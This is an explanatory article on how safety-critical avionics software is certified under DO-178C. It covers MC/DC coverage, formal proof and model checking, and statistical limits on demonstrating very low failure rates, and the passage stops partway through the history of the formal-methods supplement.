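# Formal methods in safety-critical avionics, and what they show about verification in practice

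## How aircraft software is certified

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and showing that a program meets its specification. Since the early 2000s, some aircraft manufacturers have used them to replace some of the reviews and tests of their flight software. Software runs an airliner's flight controls, engines, brakes and cockpit displays, and a regulator must approve it with the rest of the aircraft before the type can enter service. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both judge software by DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe wrote jointly. The European edition is numbered ED-12C. Military regulators also use this guidance. In Australia, DASA's *Section 2 Chapter 3* gives proper application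 of DO-178C as the way to assure software.

Cost is a major reason for the manufacturers' interest in proof. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, put the cost of verification at up to seven times that of all other development activities. They report that Airbus moved formal tools from research to its production teams in 2001, and that Dassault-Aviation, the maker of Falcon business jets, ran its first experiments in 2004. The work a proof can replace depends on what the developers would otherwise have to do, which begins well before anyone writes code.

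### From a hazard to a software level

SAE International, an engineering society, covers the early work in two documents. ARP4754B deals with the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A with the methods of safety assessment. Engineers first list what the aircraft must do. For every function, they ask what would happen if it were lost, worked wrongly, or acted at the wrong moment. They class each resulting failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. They then draft an architecture and work out, often with fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine), whether it keeps each condition rare enough. Once the design is complete, they repeat the analysis on what they built. The FAA's rule in the Federal Register (2024) defines this system safety assessment as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems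 meet their safety requirements.

The failure "ground spoilers extend in flight", for example, belongs in the worst class. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown, removing the remaining lift and putting the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes work effectively. If they all rose during the approach, the aircraft could lose lift and crash.

The table's failure classes, software levels and DO-178C requirements come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025), and its probability limits come from the regulators' system safety guidance. The last column names three measures of testing, which the spoiler example later illustrates.

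| Software level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people; crew overloaded | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | Marked loss of function; higher workload; distress | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Statement |
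| D | Minor | Slight loss of capability or comfort | No calculation needed | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | None | None | None |

A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". According to Sassofia (2024), a training company that restates the European guidance, this means so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, with an average probability of at most 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 67 years to fly a billion hours.

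The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from rough arithmetic. Regulators started from an accident record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. As a working assumption, they took an aircraft to have about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ each. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately.

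Designers must also assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the older edition of the American guidance, extends the assumption to further failures on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. This is why airliners carry duplicate and triplicate equipment. If two independent channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, well within the limit.

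This multiplication does not work for software. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out from the pumps already in service, but a program does not wear out. It fails when an input triggers a mistake in it, and it will fail again whenever that input recurs. The regulatory vocabulary reflects this difference. Sassofia (2023) gives "a mistake in requirements, design, or implementation" as one meaning of the word "error". Two computers that run the same program contain the same mistake and can fail at the same instant, so the second adds no protection against it. No one knows how many mistakes remain in a finished program, or how often the aircraft will encounter the inputs that trigger them.

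For these reasons, safety engineers assign the software a level instead of a failure probability. The level determines how much evidence the developers must produce. Under DO-178C, nobody may use it as a failure rate in a fault tree. The scheme is based on the belief that more disciplined development leaves fewer dangerous mistakes, which is plausible, but DO-178C contains no measured relation between the two.

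*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA advisory circular known as AC 20-115D, describes how the system safety process sets the minimum software level from the severity of the failure conditions. In the simple case, the worst failure condition that the software could cause determines the level. The system's architecture can lower the level required. For some catastrophic conditions, ARP4754B allows two independently developed functions at level B in place of one at level A, provided that both would have to fail for the condition to occur. All later work depends on classifying the failure conditions correctly, and the hazard assessment was one of the things that went wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.

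### One requirement on its way to machine code

DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show they have been met. It does not prescribe how to write the software. A project starts with plans. The most important for the regulator is the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the applicant states the software level and how the team intends to meet each objective. Umer lists four more plans, for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The team then refines the requirements in stages and checks the result of each stage.

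Suppose the system requirement is "The ground spoilers shall extend only when the aircraft is on the ground." (This example is invented and much simpler than a real one.) The software team turns it into a high-level requirement, which states what the program must do, such as "The software shall report 'on ground' when both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or when wheel speed exceeds 70 knots." According to Moy and Ledinot's chart of the process, reviewers then check that the high-level requirement complies with the system requirement and traces back to it, that it is accurate, consistent and verifiable, that the target computer can support it, and that any algorithm in it is accurate.

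Some software requirements do not trace to a higher-level requirement. For instance, the software team may decide to read the landing-gear switches every 20 milliseconds, a figure that is not in the system requirement. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement. The team has to pass it back to the safety engineers, because they did not know of it when they assessed the hazards.

The design comes next and has two parts. The software architecture divides the program into components and defines how data moves between them. The low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly: "Function `on_ground` returns true if `left` and `right` are both true, or if `speed` is greater than 70; otherwise it returns false." Reviewers again check compliance and traceability, this time against the high-level requirement. They also check the architecture's partitioning,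 the separation that stops one component from corrupting another.

The programmer then writes the source code, here a single line of C:

`return (left && right) || (speed > 70);`

Reviewers check the source code against its low-level requirements, the architecture and the project's coding standard. Every requirement must be traceable to code, and every piece of code to a requirement, to keep unrequested functions out of the software.

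A compiler and a linker turn the source into executable object code. Engineers check the earlier steps by reading, but they check this one by running the program and comparing its outputs with both the high-level and low-level requirements. They need two kinds of test. Compliance tests use inputs within the expected range, such as both legs compressed at a wheel speed of 50 knots. Robustness tests use inputs outside that range, such as a speed of minus 5 from a broken sensor. Robustness tests also check for runtime errors, such as dividing by zero, reading beyond the end of an array or computing a number too large to store.

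The compiler could also introduce mistakes. Moy and Ledinot point out that developers rarely examine the compiler to the required standard because of the effort involved. Developers instead check what it produces, including through tests on the integrated hardware and software. This is one reason DO-178C puts so much weight on running the executable code, which tests the compiler's work as well as the programmer's.

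The full chain applies at the upper levels. Level D omits most checks on low-level requirements and source code, and the FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design data at that level. Level A has only two more objectives than level B: the strictest form of coverage, and a check on any machine code added by the compiler that has no counterpart in the source.

Level A also requires independence for more objectives than level B does. Independence means that someone other than an item's author verifies it, or that a tool does the equivalent. For instance, the person who writes tests from a low-level requirement should not be the person who coded it. A programmer who misread "exceeds 70 knots" as "70 knots or more" would probably write a test with the same mistake, and the test would pass. Umer describes a level A project with separate testing and documentation teams for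 this purpose. Independence does not help when the requirement itself is wrong and everyone reads it correctly.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the requirements, not the code, so they can test every requirement and still leave parts of the program unexecuted. Structural coverage analysis finds those parts. A tool records which code runs during the tests, and the team investigates any code the tests missed. Moy and Ledinot give the possible explanations: gaps in the test cases, inadequate requirements, or extraneous code. Adding a test only to reach 100 percent coverage would defeat the purpose of the analysis.

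The spoiler logic shows how DO-178C's three measures differ. It has three conditions, which are true-or-false expressions with no "and" or "or" inside them: the left leg is compressed (A), the right leg is compressed (B), and the wheel speed is above 70 knots (C). The whole expression, "(A and B) or C", is a decision, and in this example the program extends the spoilers if it is true.

Statement coverage means the tests execute every statement at least once. One test with a true outcome is enough here, since it reaches the command that extends the spoilers. Decision coverage means every decision comes out both true and false. Two tests achieve this here: one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the faulty decision, "(A or B) or C", would still give the right result in both tests, but the spoilers would extend with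 only one leg on the runway.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is meant to expose slips of this kind. On top of decision coverage, each condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The usual way to show it is a pair of tests that differ in one condition only and have different outcomes. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | (A and B) or C |
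|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have opposite outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C. Test 2 now exposes the mistyped "or", because the faulty program returns true where the tester expected false.

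Three conditions have eight combinations, so MC/DC halves the number of tests here. A decision with *n* independent conditions usually needs *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Running only four tests leaves four of the eight rows unchecked. Each of those rows could hold either answer, so 2⁴ = 16 different truth tables agree with the tests, and only one of them is right. One of the fifteen wrong tables belongs to "(A and B) exclusive-or C", which is true when exactly one side is true. A programmer could write this by mistake in the C language by typing `!=` instead of `||`. The faulty program passes all four tests, and the same pairs of tests demonstrate full MC/DC on it. It gives the wrong answer when A, B and C are all true, which happens in an ordinary landing, when both legs are compressed and the wheels are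 spinning fast.

A competent tester would include an ordinary landing because the requirement plainly covers it, but no one would have added the case based on the coverage figure alone. This is why DO-178C starts from requirements and uses coverage only to check the tests.

MC/DC tests can also miss an error inside a condition. If the programmer had typed 17 instead of 70, tests at 0 and 100 knots would still make C false and true as planned, and only a test between 17 and 70 knots would reveal the mistake. Researchers have planted faults in programs to study how many mistakes MC/DC test sets catch in practice.

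A more serious limit is that coverage only compares tests with code, so it cannot reveal a case that nobody thought to put in the requirements, because there is no code for that case to leave uncovered. In a crosswind landing on a flooded runway, for example, the left leg may be compressed while the right leg is still light and the wheels skid over the water without spinning up. The aircraft is on the ground, but A is true and B and C are false, so the program keeps the spoilers shut, which is the expected result in Test 3. The pilot cannot stop, even though all the tests pass, coverage is complete, and the code matches its low-level requirement exactly.

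### The editions in force in late 2026

DO-178C dates from 13 December 2011 and ED-12C from January 2012. Both are still current, as are DO-178C's companion documents of the same date, including DO-330 on tool qualification, DO-331 on model-based development and DO-333 on formal methods. Their authority comes from the regulators. The FAA lists its circular AC 20-115D as active, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) is the European counterpart. Both agencies treat DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, but not the only one. In Europe, an applicant using another method must show that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for the particular product. For whole systems, the current American guidance is AC 25.1309-1B, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

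Under AC 20-115D, a developer may still use processes established under the previous edition, DO-178B (1992), for new software if, among other conditions, the processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and have not changed significantly. If those processes include formal methods, the FAA must have accepted them on an earlier certified project. A developer who uses DO-178B processes in this way may not claim compliance with DO-178C.

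The published work programme does not include a revision of DO-178C, though some of its companion documents will change. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that a list of requested changes to DO-330 (tool qualification), DO-331 (model-based development) and DO-248C (supporting explanations) was accepted in December 2025. The list does not include the formal methods supplement. EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025) is the European edition of the same committee's plan. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-117*, gives target dates of June 2029 for DO-330 and DO-248C, and June 2030 for DO-331.

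Another supplement, DO-395, will cover off-the-shelf and open-source software. RTCA planned to release it first for levels C and D, then for A and B (*Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards*, 2024). The FAA (2025) linked the supplement to a "potential" revision of AC 20-115D, and a March status report (FAA, 2026) still listed it among documents in work. At the December 2025 meeting, an FAA representative said the agency wanted to see how industry used the finished document before deciding about levels A and B.

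This slow pace is partly deliberate. In December 2004, RTCA and EUROCAE approved the committee that wrote DO-178C, which took seven years to finish its work. Its members saw no need to make compliance harder, and *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) describes their aim as improvement "without raising the bar". Similarly, the present committee's new documents should not force changes on finished or current projects.

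### Three families of formal analysis

The 2004 committee's list of improvements included recognising formal methods as an acceptable alternative means of compliance. The result was DO-333, which allows mathematical analysis to replace some testing under certain conditions. Moy and Ledinot quote its definition of a formal method as "a formal model combined with a formal analysis". A model is formal if its notation has a mathematically exact meaning. Source code can serve as a formal model if the language, or the part of it in use, is exact enough. Formal analyses fall into three families.

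Deductive proof checks a program against a contract, which consists of a precondition defining the inputs a function may receive and a postcondition defining what must then be true of its result. Both go back to the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's work in 1969. From the code and the contract, a tool derives logical formulas that must hold if the code is right, and a theorem prover tries to prove them. For `on_ground`, it must prove that the code's result matches the low-level requirement for every value of `left`, `right` and `speed`. The faulty version with `!=` cannot pass because the formula is false when both legs are compressed at 100 knots. The proof covers all eight combinations and every speed, so it would also expose the mistyped 17, but somebody has to write the contracts. Caveat, Frama-C and SPARK all support deductive proof, though Frama-C also contains other kinds of tools.

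In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and specifies a property such as "the spoiler command is never on while the aircraft is in the air". A tool then automatically explores every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, which is often the most useful part of the result. Thirty true-or-false variables already allow more than a billion states, so the search may never finish on a large program, a problem known as state explosion.

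Abstract interpretation calculates with approximations that cover everything a program can do, instead of enumerating each possibility. A simple version tracks a range for each variable. If `speed` lies between 0 and 300, then `speed + 1` lies between 1 and 301, so dividing by `speed + 1` can never cause a division-by-zero error. A tool that uses this method needs no contracts and can analyze a whole program. Astrée works this way, but with far more refined approximations than plain ranges. Its designers built it to find runtime errors in a restricted class of embedded software.

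The approximation can cause false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur in the real program. Suppose a program divides by *x* − *x* + 1, where *x* lies between 0 and 10. The divisor is always 1, but a tool that tracks only ranges calculates that *x* − *x* lies between −10 and 10, so the divisor lies between −9 and 11, and it warns of a possible division by zero. An engineer must examine each false alarm and either explain why the error cannot occur or make the analysis more precise, so a tool that produces thousands of them is useless in practice.

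Missing a real error would be worse than raising a false alarm. An analysis is sound if, given its assumptions, it never reports a property as true when the property can be false. The range calculation above is sound because it overestimates what the program can do and leaves nothing out. A tool that suppressed doubtful warnings to spare its users would be unsound, and a lack of warnings from it would prove nothing. Moy and Ledinot state that DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. Even a sound tool's guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. If the analysis assumes that `speed` lies between 0 and 300 but a damaged sensor delivers −1, then `speed + 1` is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

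## What testing and proof can show in principle

### How long a failure-free test must run

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that no feasible amount of testing could show, by counting failures, whether software meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

In their model of failure, every set of inputs a flight-control program reads has the same small probability *p* of triggering a failure. The program reads a new set ten or more times a second. If it reads *K* sets an hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very close to e^(−λ*t*), where λ = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

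A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of λ can work out the length of the test from this. A program that bad would still get through a test of *T* hours with probability e^(−λ*T*). The tester picks a small risk α of being fooled in this way and makes the test long enough that e^(−λ*T*) = α. Taking logarithms gives

*T* = −ln(α) / λ

For 99 percent confidence, α is 0.01 and −ln(α) is about 4.6. The table gives the results for four failure rates.

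| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

These are the best cases, in which no machine has a failure. If a failure occurs, the developers fix the program, and the fixed version counts as a new program with no test hours.

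Developers could instead extrapolate from how reliability improves as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution.

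Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one execution in a million, independently of the others, and the program runs once a second, the combined system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a failure rate anywhere from zero to about one in 100 hours. Experiments have found that separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts, and no feasible test could establish independence at the low failure rates required. If each version failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, independence would imply a joint failure rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a test lasting a hundred years would still probably show no joint failure.

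Computers have become much faster since 1993, which weakens the argument that testing would take too long. A thousand machines that each simulated flight a hundred times faster than real time would complete 4.6 billion hours in about five years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. They instead question whether the simulated inputs match real flights, and whether the program that marks each output right or wrong is trustworthy. A billion simulated landings would not reveal the flooded-runway fault in the spoiler example if the simulator had no flooded runways.

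### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini instead asked how likely a program that has already run for *t*₀ hours without failing is to run for another *t* hours without failure. Their method is Bayesian. An observer begins with a belief about how likely each failure rate is and revises it using the evidence.

Take an observer who knows almost nothing and treats all failure rates as equally likely. After *t*₀ failure-free hours, high rates have become implausible, and the belief in each rate λ has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λ*t*) over this belief gives

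P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99 percent chance of completing a ten-hour flight and about one chance in a million of running another billion hours.

An observer with good reasons to trust the program will be more optimistic, but mostly because of those reasons rather than the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must practically believe this before the test starts.

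A development method's past successes also give only modest support for believing that the next system will be reliable enough. If a method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, and the observer had no prior view of the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 92 percent. "Success" here means that a system achieved the required reliability, which nobody could measure for the earlier systems either.

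DO-178A, the 1985 edition of the aviation guidance, also said that methods for estimating the probability of software errors did not give results trustworthy enough for certification, so it set no numerical requirement. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. By 2011 they had seen others use the same mathematics to defend the guidance, arguing that nobody should be asked to demonstrate a probability of 10⁻⁹ because nobody can. They still wanted the uncertainty stated as a probability, so that people deciding whether to deploy a system could see how much of their confidence was not based on measurement.

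### Fleet experience and the chance that software has no faults

Airlines accumulate far more operating hours than any laboratory can, but the fleet of 5,000 aircraft in the earlier example, flying a total of 15 million hours a year, would still need about 300 years to reach 4.6 billion hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) puts the Airbus A320 family's total at more than 62 million flights. If software had caused no catastrophe on any of them, we could conclude with 99 percent confidence that the probability of such a failure was below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. This evidence is also available only after passengers have flown, and it applies only to the software and conditions of use that produced it.

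Some operational evidence can carry over when the operating context changes, but only to a limited extent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example from self-driving vehicles. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding up to 1,000 from the old one raises an assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 percent. Confidence then levels off at a limit set by the assessor's initial beliefs.

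A more promising reply changes the question. A program with no dangerous faults will never fail dangerously, however long it flies. Rushby and colleagues let *p* be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and *q* its probability of failure on each flight if it is not. The probability of surviving *n* flights is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first does not depend on *n*. If *p* is 0.99, the software has at least a 99 percent chance of getting through the entire life of the aircraft type without failing. Proofs, reviews and careful development bear on *p* because they aim to leave no faults behind, but they provide little information about *q*.

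Nobody would accept the first term alone, because if the software were faulty, it might fail on one flight in a hundred. Flight testing gives some protection, but it covers perhaps 1,000 flights, and a successful aircraft type will make 100 million or more. Rushby and colleagues answer that a regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with more aircraft, and so on. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping". *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the idea to control how fast operators roll out a new type of system.

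An assessor still needs some belief about *q*, and experts have little experience from which to form one. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the choice by taking the belief that gives the worst prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that, once the assessor has fixed *p*, the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single value of *q*. Suppose a system has completed some period without failure and the assessor wants to predict another of the same length. Writing *x* for the chance that a faulty program gets through one such period, the prediction is

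(*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*²) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*)

A faulty program would almost certainly have failed already if *x* is near zero, and will probably keep surviving if *x* is near one. The prediction is lowest between these extremes. When *p* is 0.5, the minimum is 83 percent, at *x* ≈ 0.41, and when *p* is 0.9, the minimum is 97 percent. With the same clean record, the ignorant observer could claim only 50 percent.

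Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a belief that is conservative for one claim may be optimistic for another, so an assessor cannot work out the worst case once and reuse it. The usual calculations also treat demands as independent trials, and small departures from independence can change the answer substantially. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the assessor is sure that the program has faults and suspects that the tests resemble one another, a very long run of successes can eventually *reduce* confidence, because the run looks more and more like one test repeated. This does not happen if the assessor allows that the program might be fault-free.

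The larger difficulty is justifying *p*. Some doubt always remains, and it can outweigh everything else. In an example from a workshop talk by Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90 percent sure of an argument that the chance of an accident is 10⁻⁷ per mission, but thinks the chance could be 10⁻² if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. Lowering the 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ would barely change that total.

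### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Designers can make better use of a probability of perfection by applying it to a small component. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's main channel ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no mistakes. Either that channel or a much simpler hard-wired one could shut the reactor down.

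Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A fails on a fraction *p*_A of the occasions when the reactor needs it, and *p*_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one occasion on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail at once, and B cannot fail if it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B: it fails every time A does. This gives

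P(system fails when needed) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, and knowing it would give no information about whether A will fail on a particular occasion. The known failure rates of two ordinary channels can't be multiplied in this way, since a situation that makes one fail is likely to be hard for the other too.

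In practice, assessors do not know *p*_A or *p*_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. A failure of A during testing might make them suspect the requirements that both channels share. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such doubts into a probability *C* that some common cause makes both channels useless. With *P*_A and *P*_B as the assessors' estimates when there is no common cause, the bound becomes

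*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

The suggested values are 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *P*_A and 10⁻² for *P*_B, which give about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary statistical testing can support the figure for A, and the figure for B requires only 99 percent confidence in a very simple device.

The result assumes that either channel alone can make the system safe, that the tests of A resemble real use, and that *C* covers every shared weakness. *C* also limits what the method can achieve. Reducing both *P*_A and *P*_B to 10⁻⁴ brings their product down to 10⁻⁸, but *C* keeps the bound near 10⁻⁵. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) offers a method that doesn't require the assessor's beliefs about the two channels to be independent. The assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts, so 95 percent confidence that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent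 confidence that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴ give 85 percent confidence in 10⁻⁸.

An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by shutting it down, as a reactor can. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the analysis to a design in which a complex channel flies the aircraft and a simple monitor raises an alarm when that channel fails, so that another system can take over. A monitor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect could cut the rate of undetected failures by a factor of up to a thousand, not counting failures in any sensors or other parts that the two share.

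A monitor can also raise a false alarm. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded.

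### Where a proof stops

Littlewood and Rushby chose the word "perfect" to mean free from dangerous failures, as distinct from "correct", which is always relative to a specification. A proof establishes only the stated property. Even if an analysis shows that `on_ground` can never cause a runtime error, the function might still return "true" in mid-air.

A proof also concerns a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings. In ordinary arithmetic, *x* + 1 is always greater than *x*, but a computer's 32-bit integers have a largest value, and a proof that used ordinary arithmetic would miss the overflow when 1 is added to it. The analyst can model the machine's arithmetic, but the model will still leave out other things, such as a processor that departs from its manual or a sensor that fails in a way nobody foresaw. Structural engineers deal with this gap by making a beam stronger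 than the calculation requires. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable margin, since a tiny change in the input can change the output completely.

The proof may also be wrong, because of human error or a bug in the tool. Better tools reduce this risk, and Littlewood and Strigini considered it the lesser problem. But a flawed proof provides no estimate of the program's failure rate, which could be very low or very high.

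The theory of computation also shows that no tool can take any program and always decide correctly whether it will ever divide by zero. If such a tool existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tool on its own code, then stops if the result is "it will divide by zero" and divides by zero if the result is "it will not". The tool would be wrong in either case. The same reasoning applies to almost every interesting question about what programs do, and logicians call such questions undecidable.

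Strictly, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this exception is of little practical use.

Engineers routinely use tools to prove things about particular programs, but undecidability means that a sound tool has to give something up. It can run automatically on any program and raise some false alarms. It can accept only programs written in a restricted style, for which its approximations are precise. Or it can rely on people to supply contracts and loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. Moy and Ledinot apply the same theory to code that corresponds to no requirement. They argue that any practical tool will miss some of this code, so a person has to look for it.

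No method can find every missing requirement. Formal analysis can confirm that every combination of inputs has a specified output and that no two rules contradict each other. The requirement for `on_ground` passes both checks but is still wrong on the flooded runway. Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods cannot solve the general problem. Testing cannot solve it either if the testers take their expected results from the same requirements.

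### Substitutes for some purposes, complements for others

Whether proof can replace testing depends on what the tests were for. A sound proof that the source code of `on_ground` meets its low-level requirement covers every input, so further unit tests would add no evidence on that point. But unit tests also check the compiler and some of the proof's assumptions, so a team that drops them needs other evidence for both.

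For the reliability of a whole system, the two kinds of evidence reinforce each other. For example, a protection system might have to act 100 times in its life and have already passed 1,000 realistic tests. An observer who knew only this would give it a 91 percent chance of never failing. An assessor who had no test results, but was 90 percent confident from proof and review that the system had no dangerous faults, could claim a chance of at least 90 percent. With both kinds of evidence, Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case formula gives 99.6 percent. Proof makes it more likely that the system has no dangerous faults, and the tests limit how often any fault the proof missed is likely to cause a failure.

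Combining proof and testing helps less when both rest on the same mistake. If a contract, a unit test and the code all follow the same faulty requirement, the proof and the test will both pass. Flight tests, service experience and criticism from pilots can expose the mistake because they do not depend on the requirement. This is a good reason to put some of the effort that proof saves into testing the complete system rather than into more tests of single functions.

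The 90 percent in that example is an assumption. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false, and without such data an assessor has to rely on judgement. Butler and Finelli noted that researchers can compare formal verification with other methods experimentally only on programs that fail often enough to measure. Flight-critical software is meant to fail too rarely for that, so choosing a method for it requires extrapolating from those programs and reasoning about what each method covers.

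## When a proof may replace a test under the certification rules

### From alternate method to supplement

DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the guidance, briefly mentioned formal methods as a possible "alternate method", but many of its verification objectives explicitly called for tests. A manufacturer who wanted to offer a proof instead had to persuade the regulator that the proof was as good, with no agreed standard for deciding. Airbus succeeded for the A380, but Joyce (2011) notes in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that this was apparently not trivial. Hayhurst reports in *Mending the Gap* that few other developers tried.

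Users of DO-178B complained to RTCA and EUROCAE. One complaint that Joyce reproduces begins, "There is no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project." The user who wrote it wanted the guidance to explain how to handle formal methods if a project used them, but not to recommend them, and pointed out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, already recognised them.

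The joint committee that wrote DO-178C first met in March 2005 and assigned formal methods to a subgroup chaired by Hayhurst, a NASA researcher, and Duncan Brown of the engine-control firm Aero Engine Controls. Its members came from the FAA and EASA, from research institutes, from Airbus, Dassault-Aviation, Eurocopter and Rockwell Collins, and from the tool makers Praxis and AdaCore. Many of them therefore hoped to use the rules they were drafting or to sell tools under them. Joyce, another member, lists among the likely motives a growing discomfort with the limits of testing as aircraft makers put more functions on shared computers.

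Anyone who attended the main committee could vote. Cofer (2012), a subgroup member from Rockwell Collins, sums up the working definition of consensus in the talk *DO-178C* as "I can live with it." Members were to avoid both raising and lowering the bar. While the work was still under way, Ferrell (2008), a consultant who had helped draft the committee's terms of reference, wrote in *Perspectives* that its documents might be unusable, costly and even harmful to safety. But the article's main complaint was the decision to keep separate guidance for ground systems, and it does not mention formal methods.

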